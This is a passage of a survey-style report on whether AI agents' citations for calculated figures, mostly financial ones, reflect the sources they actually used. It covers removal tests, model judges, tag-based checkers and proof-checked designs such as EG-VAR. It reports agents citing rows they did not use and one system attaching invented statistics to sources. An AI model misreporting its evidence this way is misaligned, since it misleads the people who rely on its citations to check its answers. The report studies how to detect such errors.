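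A smaller experiment shows that removing one passage at a time can mislead. The experiment used 51 questions for which the search had found at least two needed passages. In seven of them (13.7%), Qwen-3 8B gave the same answer when either passage was missing but failed when both were. A tester using that method would conclude that neither passage mattered. The copied revenue figure caused the same problem, but in this experiment nobody had deliberately created duplicates.

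Jain and Vedam also found that a second copy of a passage can affect a model without affecting its answer. Qwen-3 8B's accuracy stayed the same, but the list of passages it said it had used sometimes changed. In one case, its stated confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.5 while its correct answer stayed the same. So an unchanged answer doesn't rule out every kind of influence, but a reader checking a calculation cares about influence on the number.

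*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the gap between cited and influential sources. Its system answered 7,405 questions using a 3-billion-parameter model and got 53.5% right. Its average citation score, which compares the titles of the cited articles with a reference list, was 71.6%, so the model often cited the right articles and still gave an answer that the grader rejected. The citation score measures whether the citations are correct, not whether the model used the cited articles. Testing influence takes eleven runs per question with ten documents, and the researchers switched this test off for the full set of questions.

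Their evidence about influence is a single example, a question about whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the right two articles. The researchers then removed each of the ten documents in turn. By their measure, one of the cited articles had little influence, while seven uncited documents had a lot.

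That measure is weak. It's a score between 0 and 1 that mostly counts changed words, so a reworded answer with the same meaning counts as influence. The cutoff for calling a document influential is normally the median score, so about half of the documents pass it however small their effects. The mean score in this example was 0.97. If that covers all ten documents, none can have scored much below 0.7, including the cited article with supposedly little influence. Removing almost any document seems to have made the model rewrite its whole answer, so the example is weak evidence of which documents the model relied on.

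### Sources that guide the search

An agent can depend on a source that contributes no figure to its calculation. For example, it might use an index page to find the 2025 report, then take both revenues from that report. Without the index page, the agent might never have found the report, but a reader doesn't need the page to check the 15%.

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) looked for this kind of influence in agents that search a knowledge graph. The agents move between linked entities, such as people and films, and read the texts attached to them. A typical run visited ten to twelve entities and cited about two. The study tested a standard agent, one that could cite only entities it had visited, and one that had to submit its evidence before its answer. It used the 25 questions that remained after removing those the model could answer without sources.

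| What was available to the agent | Standard agent | Evidence first | Visited entities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Graph without the entities it had cited | 36% | 32% | 40% |
| Graph without random uncited texts | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Only the entities it had cited | 68% | 28% | 24% |
| Whole graph, but only the cited entities' texts | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| Graph without entities it had visited but not cited | 68% | 68% | 60% |

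Removing the cited entities did far more harm than removing a similar amount of random material, so many of these citations pointed to evidence that the agents needed. The tests with planted words gave less favorable results for citations.

The evidence that uncited entities matter is mixed. The standard agent's drop from 76% to 68% is a difference of two answers out of 25. Removing the entities it had visited but not cited changed 32% of its answers, but removing random uncited texts changed 31%, even though that removed fewer items. For this agent, the effect may just be the usual disturbance from changing the graph.

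The two stricter agents provide better evidence. When only their cited entities remained, they answered 7 and 6 questions correctly. When the researchers restored the rest of the graph but kept the uncited texts hidden, they answered 15 and 16. The restored links probably helped the agents reach the evidence, but the agents could also see descriptive data about the uncited entities, which may have supplied some facts directly.

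When an agent does a calculation, a tester can run two tests to check whether an index page supplied a figure or only guided the search. The first is to rerun the whole agent without the page, and the second is to repeat only the final calculation step with the page removed from the context. If the answer changes in the first test but not in the second, the page only guided the search. The second test requires the ability to replay individual steps, which the survey of evidence tracing recommends.

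### Finding the smallest text that reproduces an answer

Keeping only the cited sources tests whether they are enough to produce the answer. BLIP, a program by Lin and colleagues, uses this test to search for a small part of a text from which the same model gives the same answer. It splits the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance to the question and answer, and adds blocks until the model reproduces its answer. It then tries deleting sentences, one at a time or in increasingly large groups, and keeps each deletion that doesn't change the answer. It stops when removing any remaining sentence would change the answer.

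Models were much worse than BLIP at picking out text that is enough to reproduce an answer. Several models were shown a question, its answer and the full text, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. Across five datasets, the sentences they named were enough to reproduce the answer in about 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. BLIP succeeds every time because it keeps checking until it has a text that reproduces the answer. That text was 3–11% of the original on average, and finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the question.

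The researchers also tried 200 questions about large tables for which the correct supporting rows were known. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96–100% of the questions, compared with 58–83% when a model named the rows itself. This helps people who have to check an answer against a long document.

But a text that is enough to reproduce an answer isn't necessarily the text that the model used. Lin and colleagues point out that if a model averages the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, BLIP may return only the 3, because the average of 3 alone is also 3. In another of their examples, the question is when a scientific paper appeared, and BLIP can return an entry from the paper's reference list for a different paper from the same year.

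The growth example has a similar trap. If the chairman's letter says that revenue rose 15%, that sentence alone reproduces the answer, even if the agent never read the letter and calculated the rate from the two revenue rows. And if the model remembers the rate, it may need no text at all. (An empty result would at least be a useful warning.)

Like a witness in *MemDerive*, BLIP's result contains nothing that can be removed. But a witness for the average would contain all five numbers because it has to support the derivation, whereas BLIP only requires the model to repeat its answer. BLIP reports that its method works well for looking things up, counting, and adding positive numbers, but is less useful for averages and for conditions on totals. Growth rates are probably difficult too, since they can also stay the same when the records behind them change.

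### Have researchers tested agents that calculate?

None of the studies in this section tests an agent that searches for data, calculates and cites its sources.

| Study | Task | Does the system search by itself? | Does it calculate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Judging claims against a table | No | Simple comparisons at most |
| Wallat and colleagues | Answering from five passages | No | No |
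| Khan and Bhuyan | Answering from five passages | No (switched off) | No |
| Jain and Vedam | Combining facts from several passages | No | Rarely |
| Faizan and Alharthi | Combining facts from several passages | No | Rarely |
| Terrenzi and colleagues | Combining facts from a knowledge graph | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Questions about a given text or table | No | In 2–6% of the text questions |

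In the DataTrace pilot, Kwok and colleagues blocked an agent's access to records it needed. This is the closest test of an agent on numerical data, but the agent had to identify the cause of a fault rather than calculate a figure.

It's hard to say whether calculating agents would do better or worse. They would probably answer from memory less often when the data are private or new than when the questions are about Wikipedia. But a calculation needs several figures, and filings repeat many numbers, which makes it easier for an agent to cite a row it didn't use and harder for a tester to notice.

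The tests should work better on calculations. Removing the records behind Vera's two trips one at a time takes nine extra runs, and removing every pair takes another 36, which is a lot of computation if each run involves dozens of tool calls. Altering the numbers can test several records at once. If the tester changes the 2024 revenue to 368 and the 2025 revenue to 552 in the same run, an agent that uses both altered rows answers 50%. It answers 25% if it uses only the altered 2024 row, 38% if it uses only the altered 2025 row, and 15% if it uses neither. A single run therefore shows which of the two cited rows the answer depended on, as long as the agent does the arithmetic correctly.

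## How reliably do automatic checks catch wrong citations?

Rerunning an agent on altered filings takes too long to do for every answer, so most automatic checks work from one finished answer and its sources. They can show whether a source supports the answer, but not whether the agent used it. Some compare characters, some compare what the numbers refer to, and others have a second language model decide.

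### What each kind of check can see

In the growth example, where the 2025 revenue and the order backlog are both 460, each kind of check can miss a wrong citation for that number.

| Check | What it compares | A wrong citation that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The agent's quotation and the text at the cited place | An accurate quotation of the backlog row |
| Signed number at the cited place | The operand, with its sign, and the cited cell | Any cell that contains 460 |
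| Entity, period and metric | What the cited number refers to and what the question asks for | A 2025 revenue figure that the company has since restated |
| Model judge | The claim and the cited text as a whole | Hard to predict |

Exact quotation is the crudest of these checks, but it is sometimes stricter than the number check. It fails an agent that quotes "$460 million" from a cell that contains only "460", but the number check accepts that quotation. The number check, however, fails an operand of 25 if the cell contains (25), which is accounting notation for −25. Matching the entity, period and metric avoids both problems if the software correctly identifies what each number refers to.

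A check of individual operands also needs a separate citation for each one, not just one for the final 15%.

### Three checks on the same 192 answers

*Same-Number Citation Swaps* compares exact quotation, the number rule and a model judge on the same calculations. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 96 FinQA questions twice each. Each question needs one arithmetic operation. Every trace contains two operands, the location and quotation for each, and an operation that ordinary software then carries out.

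Of the 192 results, 170 matched the answer key. An AI assistant reviewed the cited places and found that they supported the figures in 153 results and did not in 37, with two unclear. In 27 results, the answer was correct but the citations didn't support it, although the right evidence was elsewhere in the same excerpt.

The judge was Jev, a closed model that the company TypeSafe released for early access in September 2026. Models of this type return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). Here, Jev gave the probability that the cited evidence supported the operands in the roles the question required.

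| Rule for accepting a trace | Accepted | Accepted with unsupported citations | Accepted with correct answer and supported citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 122 | 2 | 117 |
| Signed number at the cited place | 154 | 2 | 141 |
| Judge's probability at least 0.8 | 146 | 1 | 142 |
| Judge's probability at least 0.5 | 159 | 6 | 143 |

The exact-quotation check caught all 27 correct answers with unsupported citations, but it also rejected 33 traces with valid citations. The number rule accepted 31 of those 33, because the number was at the cited place, and it didn't let through any more unsupported traces.

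The judge at a cutoff of 0.8 also withheld all 27, but the highest probability it gave any of them was 0.79. It accepted one more trace that was right in both respects than the number rule did. It gained two traces from a single question, where the model correctly used a negative tax benefit as a positive amount and the number rule rejected both because of the sign. It lost one valid trace on another question. Because the net gain depends on one question out of 96, it is no evidence that the judge is better.

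The comparison isn't entirely fair to the judge, because the researchers added the number rule after seeing the judge's results. But they had also written the judge's instructions after seeing the labels.

The number rule probably did so well because GPT-4.1-mini's wrong citations mostly pointed to places that didn't contain the number. Other agents make different mistakes. In NumTrace, most failed claims had the right value but the wrong binding, which a rule that only looks for the number can't detect.

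### The right number in the wrong column

To test the judge on such errors, the researchers moved citations by hand from one cell to another with the same number. One question asks for the ratio of Intel's cumulative shareholder return to that of a technology index in 2010. Intel's figure is 157 and the index's is 191, so the answer is 157/191, or 0.82. The index was also 191 in 2011, so moving its citation from the 2010 column to the 2011 column doesn't change the operands, the arithmetic or the answer. The moved citation passes both the exact quotation check and the number rule, but a reader who follows it finds a figure for the wrong year.

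Swapping one cited cell for another is sometimes harmless. For example, one company's table lists the number 102,400 both as all the shares it bought back in one month and as the shares it bought under its announced program. According to a note, all of the purchases were part of the program, so either cell supports the answer and a checker that rejects either one is also making an error.

The researchers tested 15 swaps and considered six clearly wrong, six equivalent and three unclear. At the 0.8 cutoff, the judge accepted four of the six wrong swaps and four of the six equivalent ones, although it had separated supported from unsupported citations very well on the original traces. Six examples of each kind are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a judge can do well on ordinary traces and still fail to distinguish wrong swaps from equivalent ones.

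The table's layout seems to have influenced the judge more than the meaning of its cells. Moving a citation to another column in the same row lowered the probability the judge gave it by at most 0.045, while six of the eight swaps to a different row ended up below the cutoff. The judge's input included the whole table, with its header row, and the position of the cited cell, but the judge apparently made little use of the column headings.

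### Repeating the column heading

The researchers then repeated the heading of the cited column next to the citation, which gave the judge no new information. They tried this on the seven swaps that changed only the column. The judge had previously accepted the four wrong ones, including the Intel swap, but now withheld them all. Its probabilities for those four fell to between 0.115 and 0.620, while those for the original citations stayed at 0.950 or higher.

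But scores for the two equivalent swaps in this group also fell just below the cutoff, to an average of 0.785. The added headings made the judge more sensitive to any difference in labels, including those that don't matter.

A follow-up used 36 questions on 36 new pages. Its records came from FinQA's reference solutions instead of a model's answers, and a program chose the swaps. One human reviewer, who was not an author and said they had not seen the judge's output, labeled each pair. Only the original citation was valid in 15 pairs, both citations were valid in 19, and neither was valid in two.

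| Judge's decisions at the 0.8 cutoff | Heading not repeated | Heading repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong swaps accepted, out of 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Valid originals withheld in those 15 pairs | 5 | 6 |
| Pairs with both decisions right, out of 15 | 8 | 9 |
| Valid citations withheld in all pairs, out of 53 | 25 | 24 |

This time, the judge mostly erred by withholding valid citations. It withheld nearly half of them, though it caught 13 of 15 wrong swaps that the number rule would have accepted. On the natural traces it had accepted 145 of 153 supported citations, so the constructed records were evidently harder for it. Sixteen of the 25 valid citations it withheld had a probability of at least 0.5, so a lower cutoff would recover many of them but would probably also accept more wrong ones.

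The human reviewer and the AI assistant disagreed on eight of the 36 pairs. Without those eight, the gain from repeating the heading disappears, and both conditions have the same number of pairs with both decisions right. The disagreement also raises doubts about the earlier results, which depend entirely on the assistant's labels.

In the follow-up, the judge's probability could vary by as much as 0.18 between runs, even with the same question and source. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), a review of early studies of Jev, reports less instability, with 4 of 510 labels changing when researchers repeated a test. How often labels change depends on how many cases are close to the cutoff.

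### Matching numbers to tagged filings

A table cell contains only a number, so software has to work out its meaning from the surrounding headings. US companies also file their accounts in a machine-readable format called XBRL, which tags each figure with its concept (such as net income), period and unit. With these tags, a program can compare the meanings of figures directly.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, use the tags to check calculated answers. A question might ask for Apple's total operating expenses in fiscal 2025, with that total hidden. VeriFin works as follows:

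1. A language model reads the question and proposes the metric, period, unit, operands and formula.
2. Ordinary software looks for a filed fact for each operand with the right concept, period and unit. It takes the value from the filing and ignores whatever number the model read.
3. The software looks for an independent authority for the formula, such as the question itself, the additions and subtractions that the company declares in its filing, or a list of standard definitions.
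4. Z3, a program that tests whether mathematical statements can all be true together, compares the result with the agent's answer, allowing for rounding.

Apple's filed figures are $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, so the answer must be their sum, $62,151 million. VeriFin accepts an answer that matches, rejects one that doesn't, and abstains if it can't establish a fact or a formula.

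Hall and colleagues tested an automatic check on answers from six models to three sets of questions. Across all 18 combinations, it accepted no answer that they knew to be wrong. The results for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, also show the check's drawback.

| Question set | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
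| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 28 | 0 | 80 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 20 |

On XBRLFiling, GPT-5.5 got three of the 600 questions wrong. VeriFin rejected those three along with 37 correct answers, so a rejection was usually a false alarm. Some false alarms across the tests came from VeriFin's binding errors. In one case, it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026.

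VeriFin is more useful when the model being checked makes more mistakes. Qwen3-30B, an open model, got far more of the same 600 questions wrong. A model judge accepted 87 of its wrong answers and 166 of its correct ones, while VeriFin accepted none of the wrong answers and 304 of the correct ones.

The test conditions favored VeriFin. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, and VeriFin uses those same calculations as an authority for formulas. For FinanceBench, they added 19 definitions to VeriFin's list of metrics. Some of the perfect scores are also based on few cases. Qwen2.5-7B had only ten accepted answers on FinanceBench, so the true share of correct ones could be as low as 69%.

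A bigger limitation for checking citations is that VeriFin doesn't read them. It finds its own evidence and checks only the number, so it would accept a correct growth rate even if the agent cited the backlog row as its source. To check the citation, a developer would have to compare the cell the agent cited with the fact VeriFin found. Hall and colleagues don't test this comparison.

### Checking one claim at a time

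Many answers contain several claims, some in words rather than numbers. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and assigns each to one of six types, because a date needs a different check from a ratio. For a claim about a stated number, the system extracts the value, unit, period and entity and looks for a matching table cell. For a calculated number, it picks one of 47 formula templates, takes the operands from table cells and repeats the calculation, allowing a difference of 0.5%. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate GPT-4o, then classifies the claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

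Three financial experts labeled 1,200 answers claim by claim. The system detected 90.2% of the unsupported claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. For calculated claims, its F1 score was 90.2%, against 71.3% for SelfCheckGPT, a general method that gives a model the same question several times and checks the answers for inconsistencies. In a separate check on 200 examples, the experts agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts in 94.1% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

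Small errors were harder to find. The system caught only 71.4% of the 50 claims whose numbers were within 5% of the true value. This matters for citations because an agent that takes a figure from a neighboring year or an earlier version of the accounts will often be off by only a few percent.

Twenty-four analysts at a financial firm also used the system for four weeks and reported 27 errors that it had missed, 56% of them in calculated figures. The analysts could report only the errors they noticed, so the real number was probably higher. Guo and colleagues call errors in calculated figures the hardest for people to catch.

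FinGround also replaces unsupported claims and attaches citations to individual cells. Guo and colleagues report that the citations FinGround writes have a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 87.6% on FinanceBench, compared with 68.4% and 54.2% for GPT-4o. Like VeriFin, FinGround searches for evidence that supports a claim, and it can find that evidence even when the agent cited something else.

### How the financial checks do on agents' answers

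Most of the questions in these tests come with a table or a filing. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, built a similar checker and also ran it on 357 answers from agents that had queried financial tables in several steps. Of those answers, 190 were wrong.

Guan and colleagues had a language model sort the 190 errors by their earliest cause. It attributed 145 (76%) to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to arithmetic, accounting signs or totals. No human checked the sorting, but if it is even roughly right, repeating an agent's arithmetic will catch very few of its mistakes. In one case, an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Both figures were real, and the calculation ran without an error.

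FinVerify first has a model quote the evidence for each operand and name its period, unit and entity. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the source or doesn't contain the number. This stops the model from inventing evidence, but Guan and colleagues point out that the model may still attach the wrong period or unit to a genuine quotation. Fixed rules then check dates, sources, comparability, accounting and definitions, and the checker accepts an answer only if it passes every rule that applies.

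| | Accept everything | Model judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 167 | 167 | 155 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 190 | 190 | 120 | 21 |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% |

FinVerify accepted far fewer wrong answers than the judge, but it also accepted fewer than half of the correct ones. Almost one in four of the answers it accepted was still wrong, whereas VeriFin had a perfect record. Agents' answers have several parts, and a checker has to interpret all of them before it can look up any facts.

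Even 76.7% may be optimistic, because Guan and colleagues derived the five groups of rules from these same 190 errors. FinVerify could also read filing tables that the judge didn't have, and the judge was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the comparison shows little about how well a strong judge would do with the same evidence.

They also ran FinVerify on the FinanceBench answers that Hall and colleagues had released. It accepted four answers labeled "wrong", but their values appear in the reference answers or follow from them. One is 20.0, where the reference has "approximately $20 billion". With samples this small, the labels on a few answers can determine whether a checker has any false accepts.

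### Judging the citations in research reports

Research agents that write long reports usually cite web pages, which don't have tagged facts, so evaluators rely on model judges. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports, then checked whether each citation's link worked, whether the page was about the same topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence.

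GPT-5.4's links worked 100% of the time and 93.7% of its citations were on topic, but the judge found that only 47.7% supported the facts they were cited for. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on this last check, at 76.8%. A checker that tests only whether links work and pages are relevant would miss most unsupported citations. Support also declined as the agents searched more. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

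It's unclear how far these numbers apply to calculations, because the judge checks each sentence against one source at a time. In the growth example, neither annual report supports the 15% figure alone, so a strict judge would fail both citations even though the two reports together support it. This may also explain part of the decline with more searching, since an agent that has read more sources may write more sentences that combine them.

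Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Several of them worked on a follow-up, *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight judges. The team planted errors in a long report. Six models then proposed labels for 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a human reviewed every label.

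The judges' agreement with these labels on whether the source supports the facts ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. The differences between judges were within the margin of error, although the most expensive cost about 50 times as much per decision as the cheapest. Paying for a stronger judge therefore doesn't clearly help, at least among models from before the summer of 2026.

The six labeling models disagreed about factual support for 115 pairs, and on these each model matched the human's final decision only 43–67% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't trust any one of these models to settle a hard case. The human also worked from the models' proposals, which may have made overall agreement higher than it would have been with independent labels.

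### What the judge is told about a source

A model judge's decision also depends on the information that comes with the source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether model judges notice that a cited document is no longer in force. With a correct record of which documents had replaced which, the judges did almost as well as a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted some links, so the record showed only that no replacement was recorded for those documents, which was true. With this incomplete record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did with the texts alone.

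When the researchers labeled the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges went most of the way back to how they had performed with the texts alone, including raising false alarms. So incomplete information can be worse than none if the judge assumes it is complete. In finance, a database that lacks the latest restatement of a company's accounts might similarly lead a judge to approve the old figure.

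### Finding where a citation went wrong

In systems with several agents, a citation can get lost on the way to the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each agent's output with what that agent received. Suppose one agent passes on the 2024 revenue with a citation to the first report and the 2025 revenue with a citation to the second. The main agent, called the orchestrator, then writes that revenue grew 15% and cites only the second report. The method checks this sentence in five steps:

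1. A model finds the passages in the orchestrator's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. The model identifies the citations attached to each of these passages.
3. It drops the passages that have no citation and checks whether the rest still support the sentence.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations the sentence repeats and checks support once more.

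In this example, the last check should fail because the 2025 revenue alone doesn't give a growth rate, so the method would report insufficient citations. The method suits calculations better than checking one source at a time because it considers all of a sentence's sources together. If it finds no error at one agent, it continues with the agent that supplied the passage.

In AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes rather than hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. The researchers often found that it had attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

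To validate the method, human annotators classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, and the method gave the same label for 76% of them (kappa 0.62). Two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.71, so the method agreed with humans nearly as well as a second human did. The annotators and the method also agreed on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. With only 50 sentences, the true rate of label agreement could plausibly be between about 63% and 86%.

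Hirsch and colleagues apply the method only to running text, not to numbers in tables. If the orchestrator puts its 15% in a table of growth rates instead of a sentence, nothing checks the citation next to it.

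## Can an agent be built so that every figure traces back to its source?

A developer can have the software record the link between each figure and its source while the agent works, rather than check the finished answer, and withhold any figure without a recorded link. This can guarantee that a number came from a logged record and that the arithmetic was valid. It is much harder to guarantee that the record was the right one, that no other record was missing, or that the agent understood the question.

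### Choosing the evidence before writing

A system can search for evidence before, during or after writing. Searching afterwards is the weakest design, because the citations can't be faithful. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of text generation with sources, classifies only 4% of approaches as searching during writing.

"Attribute First, then Generate", a 2024 method by Slobodkin and colleagues, selects the evidence before the model writes anything. According to *LAQuer* (2025), the model marks relevant passages in the sources, groups those that belong in one sentence, and then writes each sentence from its group. Each sentence cites the passages in its group. For the growth example, the model would mark the two revenue rows, group them, and write that revenue grew 15%. In a related approach, *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues,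 2024) had models first plan a text as a list of questions for it to answer. These models cited more accurately than systems without a plan.

With either method, a model can still write a growth rate from memory alongside the rows it selected. The evidence can also be incomplete, even when the model commits to it early. In the experiment by Terrenzi and colleagues, the agent that had to submit its evidence first usually couldn't answer from the entities it cited.

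### Attaching a record to every number

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a stricter rule for numbers that a model copies from a database. The retrieval software labels each value with an identifier, indicator, country, year and unit. The model has to wrap every number it writes in a tag with the value's identifier. Before the answer appears on screen, ordinary display software compares the number with the stored value and adds a verification mark if they match. A number without a tag gets no mark, and one that doesn't match gets a warning. The model can't fake the mark, because only the display software can add it.

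In one demonstration, the database gave the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, and the software flagged it because the rule required an exact match. A rule that allows rounding to whole percentages would accept 6%. The rule therefore determines how many false alarms the reader sees and how far a figure can differ from its source without being flagged.

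The software checks only the value, not the sentence around it. If the model wrote that *Indonesia's* economy grew by 5.69% and used the Philippine identifier, the software would still mark the number. It could also mark an order backlog of 460 that the model had described as revenue.

The protocol doesn't cover calculated figures yet. One way to extend it is to follow the NumTrace harness, which evaluates the model's formula using figures the model has quoted from logged passages. Anyone can then locate each operand and repeat the calculation. But most of the failing claims in the NumTrace benchmark were binding errors, which a complete log doesn't prevent.

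### Following one question through a proof checker

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) goes further with EG-VAR, a system that applies the Lean language to questions about tables. Mathematicians use Lean to write proofs of theorems, which a small trusted program called the kernel checks step by step.

One table lists sentences from the tribunals of the Spanish Inquisition, including executions in person and "in effigy" (of a figure that stood in for the convict). The question is how many more executions of both kinds there were in Córdoba than in Valencia. EG-VAR answers it as follows:

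1. Before any question arrives, a preparation step records what the results of each tool mean for this table. One such statement is that the sum of a given column, over rows where the tribunal is Córdoba, is the number of people executed in person there. Ren calls these statements "lifts".
2. The question becomes a formal goal: find a number equal to (a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the two kinds of executions in Córdoba, and b₁ and b₂ are those in Valencia.
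3. The model requests the four sums. Ordinary software calculates them as 17, 19, 2 and 0, logs each call, and issues a certificate for each result. The model can use these certificates but can't create them.
4. The model proposes 34 and writes a proof that connects this number to the four certificates through the lifts.
5. The kernel checks the proof. If it is valid, the system labels 34 "verified" and saves the proof, so that others can check it again without running the model. If not, the model can try again, and the system abstains if it runs out of attempts.

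Ren proves that a verified answer in this design depends only on the results of logged tool calls, the lifts for that table, and the fixed definitions and axioms of EG-VAR and Lean, so a figure from the model's memory can't enter the proof. Ren also proves that every inference step in an accepted proof is valid under those assumptions. A model that invents an operand, leaves out one that the goal requires, or subtracts wrongly can't get its answer verified.

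### What 120 correct answers out of 120 mean

Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a public set of questions about tables, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model answered 107 correctly when given only the table, 114 (95%) with the same tools as EG-VAR, and all 120 within EG-VAR.

EG-VAR's six extra correct answers depended heavily on the prepared formal goal it received for every question in this test. The baseline had to interpret the wording itself. One question was "Which time has the lowest local magnitude?" The baseline answered 08:36, but the reference answer is 27 November 1954. EG-VAR got it right because its goal already specified that "time" meant the date. Ren acknowledges that proof checking alone doesn't explain the difference on this question. On the other five, the baseline made mistakes such as counting 40 people instead of 14, which a correct formal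 goal also protects against.

A language model, not a human expert, drafted the goals. A second model reviewed them, and Lean checked their form. Ren looked for recurring problems across batches but didn't edit individual entries.

A second test used altered tables to see whether the model relies on the data or its memory. One version made extreme changes, such as giving Egypt a population of 12. The other made plausible changes, such as reducing Mont Blanc's height to 4,500 meters, which is lower than Monte Rosa. The table shows how many of 20 comparison questions Sonnet answered according to the altered data.

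| Altered values | Table only | Same tools | EG-VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Plausible | 10 | 18 | 20 |

In the Egyptian case, Sonnet with tools looked up 12 for Egypt and 25,252,000 for Yemen, then answered that Egypt has more people, even when the question began "According to the table below". EG-VAR can't make this mistake, because no valid proof leads from those two figures to "Egypt". But Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, also followed the data on all 40 questions when it had tools.

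A reader also may not want an answer that follows the table here. A population of 12 is plainly a data error, and a careful analyst would question it. EG-VAR certifies that Yemen is larger, because its label means only that the answer follows from the source, even when the source is wrong.

### When the model has to translate the question

In normal use, nobody has prepared a formal goal for a new question. So in Ren's last test, Sonnet wrote the goals itself, although the lifts for each table were still prepared in advance.

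| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Verified and matches the reference answer | 101 |
| Verified, but uses another defensible reading that the system logged | 5 |
| Verified, but the benchmark itself has an error | 2 |
| Verified, but the model mistranslated the question | 4 |
| Declined because Lean rejected the proof | 3 |
| Gave up before finding a proof or a goal | 5 |

Of the 112 verified answers, 101 (90%) match the reference. The ordinary agent with the same tools matched the reference on 114 of 120 questions (95%), so the fully automatic system did worse on plain accuracy. Counting the alternative readings and benchmark errors as correct raises the verified share to 108 of 112 (96%), but Ren doesn't report the baseline's score under these looser rules. On clean, single tables like these, there is no sign that a verified answer is more likely to be correct than an ordinary one.

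For a question about how many hurricanes occurred in September, the model's goal included only month entries that were exactly "September" and missed entries such as "September 1979". EG-VAR therefore verified the answer 9, but the correct number is 19. Both theorems still held, because the tool counted what the goal specified and the proof was valid. Another question was about the top five oil and gas companies, but the model's goal left out "top five", so the average included all of them.

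People can find such mistakes by reading the formal goal, and software can catch some of them. For a question about mountains in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the model's notes described filtering by country, but the goal contained no such filter. A simple comparison of the two would have exposed the error.

Ren also reports 87.5% correct for the stronger model Claude Opus 4.7. But Opus attempted only nine questions, all of which Sonnet had failed, and the figure appears to include Sonnet's results for the other 111.

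*StatClaim* (2026) uses Lean in a similar way for statistical claims. If a proof fails or takes too long, the claim stays unresolved. Users must still trust that *StatClaim*'s definitions have the right statistical meaning and that its code translates each claim correctly.

### Training an agent to record its sources

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, train the model itself to write the records. Their agent answers questions about images with seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator. With each sentence of its answer, it writes at least one record with three parts:

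- the tool call that supplied the evidence, such as "OCR_1"
- the exact piece of evidence, such as a span of text
- the relation between the evidence and the sentence, which can be quotation (direct reuse), compression (a faithful summary) or inference (a conclusion drawn from the evidence)

A checker tests whether the call took place, whether the evidence really appears in its result, and whether the relation holds. Reinforcement learning then uses this reward:

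Reward = answer correct (0 or 1) × all records valid (0 or 1) × (w₀ + w₁ × share of tool calls cited)

The weights w₀ and w₁ are fixed. A correct answer with even one bad record receives no reward, and each uncited tool call lowers the reward.

To make the training examples, the researchers used the removal test described earlier. They removed each cited piece of evidence and discarded the record if neither the answer nor the records changed. This makes the examples more likely to show real dependence on the evidence, but a model that learns to imitate them could still answer from memory and write a plausible record.

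| Training of the same 8-billion-parameter model | Correct answers | Tool calls | Provenance F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of tool use | 70.9% | 4,949 | – |
| Examples with records | 73.6% | 4,034 | 70.7% |
| Examples with records, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 3,486 | 90.5% |

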